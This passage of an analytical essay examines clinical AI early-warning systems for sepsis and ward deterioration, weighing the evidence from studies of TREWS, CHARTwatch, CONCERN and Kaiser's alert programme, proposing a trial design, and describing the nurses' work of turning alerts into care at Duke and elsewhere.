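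Finding milder cases could also have lowered the death rate, as it could have at Duke. The study's definition of sepsis required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, so whether a patient counted as having sepsis depended partly on the care she received. The number of sepsis patients rose from 7.2 a day to 7.9, but organ-failure scores at the onset of sepsis did not change, which is some evidence against this explanation.

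The researchers also found that patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a physician. For one example patient, their model predicts 7.7 hours from triage to antibiotics if the nurse made that choice and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. They suggest this is a plausible way the alert reduced deaths. However, nurses presumably chose "no infection suspected" for patients who did not look infected, and physicians would take longer to treat those patients with or without an alert. When nurses said treatment was already under way, antibiotics came about as fast as when they said they would notify a physician.

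### TREWS: when a quick answer looks like a cure

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis system from Suchi Saria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins, alerts the treating clinicians and prompts them to enter an evaluation in the record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital encounters. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. At one hospital, clinicians asked for a version that waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which gives less warning time but fewer false alarms.

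Roy Adams and colleagues published the main outcome study in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the researchers analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. A clinician confirmed the alert within three hours for about 4,200 of these patients, and confirmation took longer for nearly 2,700 (TechNewsLit). Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group after adjustment, a relative reduction of 18.7% (Physician's Weekly). Among patients whom the system also marked as high risk, the difference was 4.5 points (Medical Xpress, 2022). Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system (Medical Xpress, 2022).

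Every patient in this comparison had TREWS, so the comparison measures the difference between a prompt response to an alert and a late one. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that patients whose alerts were answered late may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could affect their survival with or without the alert.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis arrive on quiet shifts, when 12% die, and another 1,000 arrive on busy shifts, when 20% die. Clinicians answer 80% of alerts promptly on quiet shifts and 40% on busy ones. Suppose also that answering has no effect on anyone's survival.

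| | Prompt answer | Late answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet-shift patients | 800, of whom 96 die | 200, of whom 24 die |
| Busy-shift patients | 400, of whom 80 die | 600, of whom 120 die |
| All patients | 1,200, of whom 176 die | 800, of whom 144 die |
| Death rate | 14.7% | 18.0% |

Patients whose alerts are answered promptly die 3.3 percentage points less often, the same difference as in the TREWS study, even though the prompt answers have no effect. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would not remove this difference, because patients could be equally ill on both kinds of shift. The researchers would need to adjust for how busy the staff were, and hospital records often lack a good measure of that.

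Other biases are possible too. Clinicians quickly answer the alert for a patient with a fever and an obvious infection, while a patient with vague symptoms may wait longer and also be harder to treat. If a patient dies an hour after the alert, before anyone has answered it, a simple analysis puts her in the late group. Clinicians may also respond fastest to the patients who are closest to death, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many differences between the groups, but nobody can tell from their data how much bias remains.

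A more recent hospital study has the same weakness. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed 2,906 ward patients whose scores triggered an alert. Clinicians could choose whether to review the patients' treatment. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours (about 15 patients) and 2.07% of the rest (about 31). A patient whose heart stopped two hours after the alert had much less time to be reassessed than one who remained stable all day. Unless the analysis corrected for this, the alerts would appear to help even if they had no effect.

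### Toronto: the ward team, with a protocol

CHARTwatch predicts death or a move to intensive care among general medicine patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. It pages the resident physicians and the charge nurse directly. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) also describes alerts that interrupt staff less. The physicians' handover list shows each patient's risk group. The charge nurse gets an email twice a day and uses it to assign high-risk patients to more experienced nurses and avoid assigning several to the same nurse. The palliative care team receives a daily list of patients newly at high risk and asks their physicians whether a consultation would help.

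Clinicians had told the developers that they would tolerate two false alerts for every true one. The developers chose a threshold with an expected positive predictive value of 40%, or 1.5 false alerts for every true one. In live use it was 27%, or nearly three false alerts for every true one. Still, the model produced only 2.6 alerts a day among about 84 patients. That is one for every 32 patients, close to Kaiser's one for every 35, and Toronto handled them without a remote nurse.

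To prevent repeated alerts, the system sends no further pages about a patient for 48 hours after the first. It then pages again only if the patient's risk has dropped and returned to high. The developers later limited pages to each patient's first five alerts.

An alert also starts a clinical pathway, which includes taking vital signs every four hours. Average adherence rose from 65% in the first months to 74% by early 2022. This measure is generous, since it required only four sets of vital signs in 24 hours instead of the six that a four-hour schedule would produce.

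Amol Verma led both the development of CHARTwatch and its evaluation, which was published in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* in 2024. Patient Safety Learning's *Clinical evaluation of a machine learning–based early warning system for patient deterioration* (2024) reports a 26% reduction in unanticipated deaths as the main result. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the study covered 13,649 general medicine admissions before and after launch, and 8,470 admissions to other medical units that did not get alerts.

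The other units help to show whether deaths were falling throughout the hospital, but they are an imperfect comparison. CHARTwatch launched in autumn 2020, and general medicine was mainly responsible for ward patients with COVID-19, so the pandemic changed that unit's patients and staffing more than those of the other units.

The choice of outcome is also a problem, because the count of "unanticipated" deaths excludes patients who died in palliative care, and CHARTwatch prompts palliative referrals. If a dying patient moves to palliative care because of an alert, she may benefit from better care at the end of life, but she still dies, and her death no longer counts as unanticipated. Kaiser also encouraged palliative referrals, but its study avoided this problem by counting all deaths within 30 days.

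### CONCERN: a score for the whole team, tested by randomisation

CONCERN bases its predictions on what nurses do. A worried nurse checks a patient more often, at unusual times, and writes more comments. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the model turns this extra surveillance into an hourly risk score. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, other staff rarely read the notes in which nurses record their concerns. The score makes those concerns visible to the whole care team, especially physicians, and its designers wanted it to encourage nurses and physicians to talk.

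The Duke model used physicians' own orders, so physicians could receive alerts about problems they already suspected. CONCERN similarly relies on signs of nurses' suspicions, but physicians also receive the score, so they can still learn something new from it.

Researchers tested CONCERN for a year in a cluster-randomised trial, in which chance decided which hospital units got the system. The trial covered 74 units in two American health systems and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, which means one fewer death for every 250 patients (NEJM Journal Watch). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* counts 60,893 hospital encounters and gives a 35.6% lower risk of death and an 11.2% shorter stay. (The raw percentages would give a 42% lower risk, so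 the smaller figure presumably reflects statistical adjustment.)

This is stronger evidence than the other four systems have. Both groups of units were operating at the same time, so a general fall in deaths would have affected both. The comparison also does not depend on who answered an alert.

The effect is surprisingly large for a score on a screen. If the two groups were equal in size, they had roughly 170 and 290 deaths. CONCERN would have prevented four deaths per 1,000 patients, against three at Kaiser, which pays for nurses around the clock. (The comparison is rough, because the CONCERN trial counted deaths in hospital and Kaiser's study counted deaths within 30 days of an alert.)

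The result should be read with caution because randomising 74 units does not balance patients as reliably as randomising 60,893 individuals. One or two units with unusually ill patients can skew the comparison. Physicians may also work in more than one unit of a hospital and carry new habits between them, although this would tend to make any benefit look smaller. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for the medical newsletter JournalFeed, recommends that hospitals increase intensive care capacity before adopting such a system. Earlier warnings may save fewer lives where no intensive care bed is available.

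### Trials and reviews with weaker results

An earlier randomised trial was less encouraging. Kollef and colleagues (2014) sent automated deterioration alerts to a rapid response team for some patients and withheld them for others. According to Escobar and colleagues, patients with alerts had shorter hospital stays, but deaths and intensive care admissions did not change. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study and could have missed a modest benefit, but it is the closest randomised test of what Duke later did.

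Duke's old NEWS pop-up, which frontline nurses largely ignored, did not change deaths or intensive care admissions either, as Bedoya and colleagues found.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023 from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product from the record-system vendor. Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, and nurses in San Diego answered 94% of COMPOSER's. Those two systems also sent their alerts directly to the people treating the patient, so alerts can get a response without an intermediary. The comment attributes much of TREWS's better record to clinicians' involvement in its design, but notes that the systems differed in other ways.

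Even the Epic model has one favourable result. Boussina and colleagues cite a small randomised project at a single centre in which patients whose care included the score spent more days alive and out of hospital. They also cite a 142-patient randomised trial of a different sepsis model that found fewer deaths. Trials this small can easily produce large effects by chance.

*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) describes a British district hospital where a system sent abnormal vital signs from two ward areas directly to a rapid response team. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). This was a simple before-and-after study, with the same weakness as Duke's.

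The review *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a relative risk of death of 0.81 (0.71 to 0.91) with an alert system, but no clear difference in intensive care admissions. Pooling makes the average more precise but does not correct a bias the studies share. If death rates were falling in most of the hospitals, the pooled result would include that fall along with any effect of the alerts.

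*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies, only 3 of which measured what happened after hospitals put a model into use. One was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% of those receiving usual care. Faster antibiotics could plausibly reduce deaths, but that depends on which patients get them.

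Results for continuous monitoring devices with built-in alerts are also mixed. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* (2026) includes 12 studies that measured mortality, of which 5 reported better survival and 7 found no significant change.

### Does an intermediary help?

In published results, systems that use intermediaries do not generally do better than systems that alert the treating team, which suggests that intermediaries did not make the difference.

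| System | First recipient | Outside the treating team? | Compared with | Reported change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor | Remote nurse | Yes | Hospitals still waiting for it | 16% lower |
| Kollef and colleagues' alerts | Rapid response team | Yes | Randomised patients without alerts | None |
| Subbe and colleagues' alerts | Rapid response team | Yes | Earlier patients | From 8.1% to 6.5% |
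| COMPOSER | Bedside nurse | No | A forecast from earlier months | 17% lower |
| TREWS | Treating clinicians | No | Patients with late answers | 18.7% lower |
| CHARTwatch | Residents and charge nurse | No | Earlier patients and other units | 26% lower, unanticipated deaths only |
| CONCERN | Whole care team | No | Randomised units without it | 35.6% lower |
| Duke's NEWS pop-up | Frontline staff | No | Earlier patients | None |

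We can't conclude from the 35.6% and the 16% that direct alerts are better, because the two figures come from different models, patients, outcomes and study designs. Each hospital also changed several things at once. Kaiser introduced a model, remote nurses, dedicated rapid response nurses, a three-hour deadline and a palliative care protocol. If its patients did better, any of these could be the reason. For example, the rapid response nurses might have achieved much the same by walking the wards without a model.

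Kaiser came closest to testing whether it matters who receives the alerts, though not by design. Its two pilot hospitals showed scores to clinicians, and the other 19 sent them to remote nurses. Escobar and colleagues left the pilot hospitals out of their main analysis because the protocols differed, and they did not compare the two arrangements. A comparison would have been difficult to interpret anyway, because Kaiser also switched from updating scores every six hours to updating them every hour.

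One argument for an intermediary is that someone whose job is to read alerts will read them, and the treating team hears only about those that pass the chart review. Another is that an intermediary adds redundancy. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* observes that rescue usually fails because it depends on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm. Industries that need high reliability avoid depending on one person, and a hospital can do the same by notifying senior staff elsewhere.

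An intermediary adds redundancy only if frontline staff also receive the alert. Suppose a bedside nurse and a remote nurse each act correctly on 80% of true alerts, independently of each other. If both receive the alert and either can summon a physician, 96% of true alerts get through, because an alert is missed only when both nurses fail. If only the remote nurse receives it and she has to persuade the bedside nurse, both must act correctly, and 64% get through. Duke and Kaiser chose the second arrangement when they kept the scores from frontline staff. Those staff could still notice a deteriorating patient themselves, but the model's warning got through only if each person in the sequence acted on it.

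A phone call from an experienced nurse may be much harder to ignore than a pop-up. If 80% of true alerts lead to a call, and the bedside nurse acts on 95% of calls but only 40% of pop-ups, then the bedside nurse acts on 76% of true alerts with calls and 40% with pop-ups. Which method works better therefore depends on how often people respond to each kind of message and how many true alerts the nurse making the calls wrongly dismisses.

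The number of alerts also affects whether a hospital needs someone to screen them. CHARTwatch produced fewer than three a day for a whole medical service, so a separate screener would save the physicians little time. The old pop-up at Duke, however, fired too often for almost anyone to keep up. Escobar and colleagues note that Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses across 21 hospitals, which many hospitals could not do.

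### A trial that could answer the question

A fair test would randomise hospitals to direct or screened alerts and use the same model, alert threshold, and protocol for assessing and treating patients in both groups. Direct alerts would go to the patient's bedside nurse and physician. Screened alerts would go to an intermediary, who would read the chart and decide whether to call the nurse and physician.

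Both groups of hospitals would also need equal staffing. If only the screened hospitals hired more nurses, the trial would measure the value of extra nurses. The direct hospitals should therefore get the same number of rapid response nurses, who would come when the ward called but would not see the alerts.

At Duke and Kaiser, the same nurse who screened an alert also checked later that the patient had been treated. With enough hospitals, researchers could randomise screening and follow-up separately, which makes four groups: screening only, follow-up only, both and neither. They could then find out whether nurses help mainly by dismissing false alerts or by chasing antibiotics that haven't been given.

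The trial should randomise hospitals rather than patients, because otherwise the same physician would receive both kinds of alert, which might change how they treat all their patients. The analysis should follow every patient from the moment their score crosses the threshold, whether or not anyone calls, answers or agrees. Otherwise the trial would have the same bias as the TREWS comparison, because an intermediary calls about the patients who look most ill.

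Such a trial would be large. Suppose that 15.8% of alerted patients die under one arrangement, as at Kaiser, and the other reduces deaths by a tenth, to 14.2%. An ordinary trial would need about 8,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, however, so each additional one provides less new information. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample by

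1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of patients per hospital and *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between hospitals. Kaiser's hospitals averaged about 650 alerted stays a year. If *ρ* is 0.005, the multiplier is about 4.2, and each group needs about 34,000 patients. That is roughly 52 hospitals per group for a year, or more than 100 in total.

A crossover design would need far fewer hospitals. Each hospital would use one arrangement for six months and the other for the next six, in random order, so that researchers could compare the hospital with itself. If this removed all the differences between hospitals, about 25 hospitals could provide the 16,000 patients in a year. The trial would need somewhat more because conditions in a hospital change between the two periods. Staff might also keep habits from the first period, so the researchers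 should wait several weeks before counting patients in the second.

The main outcome should be death from any cause within 30 days of crossing the threshold, so that deaths after a move to palliative care are still counted. Researchers should also record how soon someone examined the patient, how many true alerts the intermediaries dismissed, and how many patients without infections received antibiotics. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how their alert affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

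A third group of hospitals could run the model but send no alerts. Without this group, the trial could find that screened and direct alerts lead to the same number of deaths, but it couldn't show whether either is better than leaving staff to find deteriorating patients themselves.

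## What work does the translation take, and who does it?

No matter who receives an alert, someone has to read the chart, judge whether the score fits the patient, decide whom to tell and when, word the message, follow it up and record the outcome. Nurses do most of this work in the hospitals that have described it in detail, but few of those hospitals have published how many hours it takes.

### A heart-failure nurse and her list

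The tasks are easiest to see when the work isn't urgent. One American health system uses a model to search medical records for patients who may have advanced heart failure. A nurse coordinator works through the model's regular reports of these patients.

The coordinator starts by reading the patient's chart. A careful reading takes a while because the stages of heart failure have no sharp boundaries, and the evidence may be spread across the health system's own records and those of other hospitals. Some flags are misleading. The model might place a patient in stage D, the most advanced, because he has had five hospital stays. If the chart shows that he was hospitalized for COVID-19, or for treatment on ECMO (a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs), and has since recovered, she dismisses the flag.

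If the flag looks right, the coordinator finds out which clinician is now looking after the patient and tells them directly that the patient is at high risk and may benefit from seeing a specialist. The clinician decides whether to refer the patient. If they do, the coordinator books the visit with the patient. The team considered automating more of this, but legal and compliance problems prevented it.

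The coordinator also records the stage she thinks each patient has reached, and the team uses her answers to check how well the model is doing. Before launch, a cardiology fellow labelled a set of patients by hand so the team could test the model on them. The coordinator meets the lead physicians every week, then tells other clinicians how to sort the flagged patients and whom to put first.

Clinicians label data, catch the model's errors, use its output to decide the next step and keep colleagues informed about how the clinic uses it. A hospital that budgets only for reading the list and making the calls omits about half of the work.

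A correct prediction doesn't always make the next step obvious. Primary care clinicians who helped design another tool, for choosing antidepressants, saw predictions of which patients were likely to drop out of treatment. Some were unsure what to do about a patient at high risk, and a more accurate model would not have helped them. Others said they would bring in a wider team to contact the patient often.

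The heart-failure coordinator can take her time over a difficult chart, but the rapid response nurses at Duke had at most a few hours and were phoning physicians they hardly knew.

### Does the score fit the patient?

The Duke nurses had to judge this from the chart because they were watching the emergency department from elsewhere in the hospital. One told Sandhu and colleagues that she looked at the patient's complaint, history, laboratory values, vital signs and medications, but relied most on the notes the emergency staff were writing. Her judgement therefore depended on what those staff had found time to write down. Patients who had just arrived had little in their charts, so some nurses waited before calling.

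Nurses at the bedside know much about their patients that is not available to a model working from written notes. *The Role of Affective Labour in Expertise* (Egher, Carboni and Wehrens, 2025) describes two acute psychiatric clinics in the Netherlands that piloted a model for predicting violence by patients. Every day, the model gave each patient a risk score based on words in the clinical notes. The nurses knew that a raised voice could be a warning sign in one patient and a sign of low blood sugar in another. They also asked what had provoked a patient, and some of what they noticed was so hard to put into words that they passed it on by imitating the patient's face or movements.

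The pilot also shows that scores can have little chance of changing care when nobody has the job of translating them. In one clinic, only the psychiatrist and the coordinator received the scores, because the clinic feared that a high score could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the other, all staff got a spreadsheet that ranked the patients. The nurses were curious about the scores, and some tried to work out how their own notes affected them. But staff did not discuss the scores at handovers or when planning treatment.

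A score that staff follow too readily is more dangerous. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in early 2026, describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada. He was helping in the emergency department when a sepsis alert flashed for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

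This is Hart's account. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI supports rather than replaces its staff's judgement. If he is right, the alert may well have been correct, since the woman could have had both sepsis and kidney failure. The mistake would then have been to base her treatment on the sepsis alert when it also depended on her kidney failure. At Duke, a physician had to confirm each case before anyone started treatment, which made this kind of error less likely.

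### Making the call

The Duke nurse first had to find out which doctor to phone. To make this easier, the hospital began using a function in the electronic record that names the physician covering each patient, and rearranged the phone numbers on the tablet (Sendak and colleagues). These changes are small, but phoning the wrong doctor at a busy moment wastes the nurse's time and the doctor's.

Timing the calls was harder. Nurses avoided calling just before a shift change and grouped patients by area of the department so that one call could cover several. If the physician was in the middle of a resuscitation, a nurse might have to wait an hour or two to get through.

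These habits were considerate, but each could delay treatment. Suppose a patient's card turns red four hours before she meets the sepsis criteria, the longest warning the model aimed to give. The nurse waits an hour for blood results and another half hour to combine the call with two others. The physician is then busy for 90 minutes, which leaves only one hour of warning. Sandhu and colleagues conclude that programs should plan for such delays through training or a better workflow.

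Nurses can also group too many patients into one call. In *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, Hao (2023) reports that the nurses decided to make only one call a day about several high-risk patients, at the physicians' quietest time. A single daily call is hard to reconcile with a model that predicted four hours ahead and a system that identified about 21 patients a day. The smaller groups that Sandhu and colleagues describe are more plausible as regular practice.

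The nurses also had to decide how to word the call. Some opened by asking how the physician was, or whether it was a good time to talk, and used the answer to judge how busy he was. One gave Sandhu and colleagues her usual script. She says who she is, names the patient and the bed, and says that he has come up as high risk. She mentions his cough, and that he has already had a lactate test and antibiotics, to show that she has read the chart and isn't making a "cold call". Then she asks whether the physician is thinking of sepsis.

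Ending on a question was tactful because it let the nurse raise the possibility of sepsis without telling a senior physician what to do, and he could reach the diagnosis himself. The question also made it easy for him to say no, and at least one nurse never argued when a physician did.

After the call, the nurses had to keep track of everyone. They began using a standard paper form alongside the tablet. In January 2019, the developers built some of the form's functions into the app, but did not try to eliminate the paper.

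### What the physicians thought of the calls

Sandhu interviewed the eight nurses and seven physicians between January and April 2019, for an average of 35 minutes each. Three nurses and one physician had helped develop Sepsis Watch, and department leaders had invited the participants, so they may have viewed the system more favorably than the staff as a whole.

Even so, the physicians were divided. They said that they paid more attention to a person than to a pop-up, and that a call caused less alarm fatigue. One compared the nurse to an air traffic controller who gathers the information and passes it to the right people. (Staff had certainly stopped paying attention to the old pop-ups. Elish (2018), in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, reports that nurses dismissed 63.4% of them. This may be where HIMSS got its claim that 63% of the alerts were false, although a dismissed alert isn't necessarily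 a false one.)

The rapid response nurse's calls saved the attending from reading the alerts, but they still interrupted work. One physician described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". The attending also had to pass the message on to the resident and the bedside nurse, which could mean tracking them down elsewhere in the department.

Some physicians thought Duke was directing the calls at the wrong people. One said that emergency physicians at a large teaching hospital think about sepsis all the time, and that the calls would be more useful to residents or to hospitals with a poor record of treating it. This objection has some merit, but recognising sepsis was only part of the problem at Duke. Patients had also often waited too long for antibiotics.

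Calls also changed behaviour in ways the nurses could not see. One physician described feeling watched by "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" and waiting for the phone to ring. He thought this was partly good, because it made him more vigilant. Others said even when they did not trust an alert, they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner.

The same feeling probably lay behind the fear of malpractice claims. One nurse recalled that physicians at first asked who she was and whether her call was about a lawsuit. A physician can close a pop-up without anyone knowing, but after a phone call, a colleague knows he was warned. This may be one reason calls work better than pop-ups, but it could also push a nervous physician to give antibiotics to patients who don't need them. The interviews include no reports of an actual claim, and relations between the nurses and physicians improved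 over time.

### What "repair work" means

Duke's developers expected surprises when they put the model into a busy hospital, so they asked Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, to study the project. She began before the launch, with about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. She and Elizabeth Anne Watkins later wrote a longer report for the research institute Data & Society. *Repairing Innovation* (2020) argues that a disruptive technology breaks some of the routines and relationships around it, and that someone has to repair these before the technology can work. An essay on the project, quoted in McNealy's *Sepsis Watch in Practice* (2020), describes repair as "creating a new set of practices and possibilities", rather than restoring the old arrangement.

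In most hospitals, attending physicians direct nurses. Sepsis Watch disrupted this hierarchy at Duke by having a nurse from another part of the hospital phone an attending to raise a diagnosis he had not asked about. Hao reports that one nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" when she heard the plan.

The usual flow of information also broke down, because one person had seen the warning and a different person had seen the patient. Royer (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of the report, explains that managers and emergency physicians also disagreed about priorities. Managers regarded the emergency department as the main place to catch sepsis, while emergency physicians did not consider it a priority there and complained that the app limited their professional discretion. That seems to contradict the physician who said that he and his colleagues think about sepsis all the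 time. But a physician will find the calls a nuisance whether he thinks sepsis is rare in his department or thinks he already has it under control.

The nurses tried to win their colleagues' cooperation. Head nurses held pizza parties to build enthusiasm among their own staff. On the phone, nurses judged physicians' moods by asking how they were and using what they knew about their schedules (Data & Society). Elish and Watkins call this emotional labour because the nurses had to manage their own feelings and the physicians' as part of the job. Dina Sarro, who co-led the rapid response nurses, told WIRED that she and her colleagues gathered more information "to arm ourselves for that phone call" because some doctors responded with indifference or suspicion (*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*). Some also asked her to explain the score, which she could not do.

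The project's leaders also did repair work. In the years before launch, they involved everyone from senior management to the IT department and tried not to seem to tell clinicians how to do their jobs. Several doctors advised Elish to say "predictive analytics" rather than "AI" or "machine learning" to their colleagues. The team also learned to present statistics to managers and individual cases to frontline clinicians.

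Little of this work appears in accounts of medical AI. Elish and Watkins attribute this to the field honouring invention and theory, "typically elite and masculine forms of work", over the daily effort of making a system function. At Duke, nurses did much of that daily work.

Another, simpler reason is that the hospital didn't count this work. The weekly reports on Sepsis Watch covered the number of patients, how long they stayed on the first list, and whether they got each part of the bundle. They didn't count calls, failed attempts to reach a physician, or nurses' time. A manager who read only these reports could see that compliance had improved, but not what the nurses had done to improve it.

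Repair work is a useful idea, but not all repair work has to do with machine learning. If Duke had given the nurses a paper checklist and told them to phone attendings about every patient who scored above 5, they would have had much the same trouble with rank, timing and phone numbers. The one difficulty the black-box model added was that no one could say why a patient had scored highly.

The evidence is also narrow, because Elish and Watkins studied only one hospital. That hospital had invited them in, and Elish co-authored papers with the Duke team. But outside foundations paid for their evaluation, while Duke Health paid for the system (Sendak and colleagues), and some findings were awkward for Duke. According to Royer, Elish and Watkins even wondered whether care improved because nurses kept reminding physicians about sepsis, rather than because of the app's alerts.

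Other settings suggest the repairs continue after launch. Rubini and Miele, in *Caring for intelligent machines*, studied a dementia unit that uses an AI system to monitor residents at night. When the system fails, the care workers go back to watching the corridors themselves. They keep adjusting the alarm settings, partly to cut false alarms and partly to suit how much each resident can safely do alone. They also turned the unit's mobile tablet into a fixed workstation because it was hard to carry while lifting or washing someone.

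### What the work costs

Duke estimated that building and launching Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 staff hours, roughly four people working full time for a year. Sendak and colleagues say this far exceeded the resources for an earlier, simpler model, which cost an estimated $220,000. They point out that Duke has since reused the infrastructure for other models, so not all of the resources should be attributed to Sepsis Watch.

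The nurses' time is a separate daily cost, and Duke does not appear to have published a figure for it. The nurse with the tablet also had other duties, so counting the whole of each 12-hour shift as Sepsis Watch work would overstate that cost.

As a rough estimate, suppose each of the 21 or so patients a day takes 25 minutes: ten for the chart, five for the call, and ten for follow-up and notes. That comes to almost nine hours of nursing a day, or about 3,200 a year. At that rate, the nurses' hours would exceed the 8,000 hours of development in two and a half years. At ten minutes per patient, it would take a little over six years. The true figure depends on how long calls lasted, how often nurses had to try again, and other things Duke could easily have measured.

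Running such a system can take more staff time each year than building one. Each of Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals has 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses, who work about 8,700 hours a year at 40 hours a week, more than Duke spent building its system. The remote nurses who screen the alerts add to those hours. But the rapid response nurses also look after other patients, and Kaiser has much better evidence than Duke that fewer patients died.

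The San Diego health system sent COMPOSER's alerts to bedside nurses, so it didn't have to create new posts. Each nurse in the study by Boussina and colleagues received fewer than two alerts a month, which added little work but also gave them very little practice. Sandhu and colleagues argue that the specialised role at Duke gave nurses enough patients to become expert at reading the alerts and talking to physicians. A bedside nurse who sees an alert every two or three weeks may never become that skilled, although she can look at the patient, which a remote expert cannot do.

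### What the nurses gained

The rapid response nurses generally liked the job. They enjoyed the detective work and took pride in being the "Sepsis Watch nurse", which one called a totally new job title. Another said she preferred it to walking around a unit turning, lifting and cleaning patients, because it let her use her mind in a different way. The nurses also thought Sepsis Watch was much more accurate than the old NEWS alerts.

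The nurses were more positive about the results than the physicians. One reason may be that the project team sent the nurses data on the program's performance, while several physicians were still asking to hear about cases they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught. The nurses had also helped design the system. People tend to think well of tools they helped make, though the nurses' involvement may also have improved the system.

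The nurses disagreed about who should do the work. One thought that anyone with a good background in general medicine could manage it. Others thought it required critical-care experience, knowledge of sepsis and the confidence to talk to attending physicians they had never met. If less specialised nurses could do the job, the hospital could keep its rapid response nurses for emergencies, but physicians might take calls from less experienced nurses less seriously. One nurse recommended using only volunteers and giving them support from management and regular feedback on results.

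Royer also concludes that hospitals should pay properly for these new kinds of expertise. She notes that any time physicians gained at Duke came with extra responsibilities for the rapid response nurses, although the physician Eric Topol has promised that AI will bring clinicians the "gift of time".

### What nurses objected to in 2025 and 2026

Duke's nurses had helped design their system and volunteered for interviews about it. Nurses elsewhere have been angrier, mostly about staffing and about tools that hospitals introduced without enough testing.

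In November 2025, members of the New York State Nurses Association rallied at City Hall and testified to the City Council that some of the city's largest private hospital systems were spending heavily on executives and AI projects while their units remained short of nurses. In January 2026, about 15,000 New York nurses were on strike for safer staffing and workplace protections (Scientific American). The strike was not chiefly about AI, but short staffing explains why nurses might resent a new alert, since each chart review takes time from a patient who is waiting.

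Mount Sinai in New York uses an AI agent called Sofiya to phone patients before heart procedures. The director of the unit says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, which is about a quarter of the hours one full-time nurse works in that time. Denash Forbes, who has nursed at Mount Sinai for 37 years, told the City Council that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work, so the net saving is smaller unless the 200 hours already account for that checking.

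UC Davis Health introduced the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 and called it "transformational". Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, found its alerts too vague to act on. When nurses asked what the device was for, managers mentioned early detection of bleeding in the brain. Beebe objected that it measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, which change late in that kind of stroke, after signs such as slurred speech or difficulty waking. UC Davis gave up the device after about a year. Beebe says nurses were catching the sickest patients faster than the BioButton did. The hospital says only that the device's alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors.

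Epic's sepsis model is more disputed. Hospitals across the country had already adopted it when independent evaluations found it substantially less accurate than its marketing had suggested. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes, and that the model's second version performs better.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. He says bedside staff must evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser replies that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously and that its care teams make the decisions.

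If Mitchell means Advance Alert Monitor and his estimate is accurate, being right half the time is a reasonable result. In the invented hospital with 125 alerts, a nurse who read every chart made calls that were right just over half the time, compared with about a quarter of the unsorted alerts. A designer would call that a success, but a bedside nurse doesn't see the alerts the screener dismissed and only knows that about half the interruptions are unnecessary. His other complaint is harder to answer, because positive predictive value does not account for the effect of leaving another patient. To judge whether the alerts justify the interruptions, Kaiser would need to know how long each evaluation takes and what the nurse would otherwise have been doing.

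Several hospital leaders now accept that nurses should be involved earlier. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, staffed his team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected. He now recommends asking nurses before doctors, and believing the nurse if they disagree. At Mount Sinai, a wound-care nurse proposed a tool to predict which patients will develop bedsores. Robbie Freeman, who runs the hospital's digital projects and used to be a bedside nurse, says many staff have adopted it, partly because the nurse who proposed it is training her colleagues to use it herself.

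## Who watches the model itself once it is in use?

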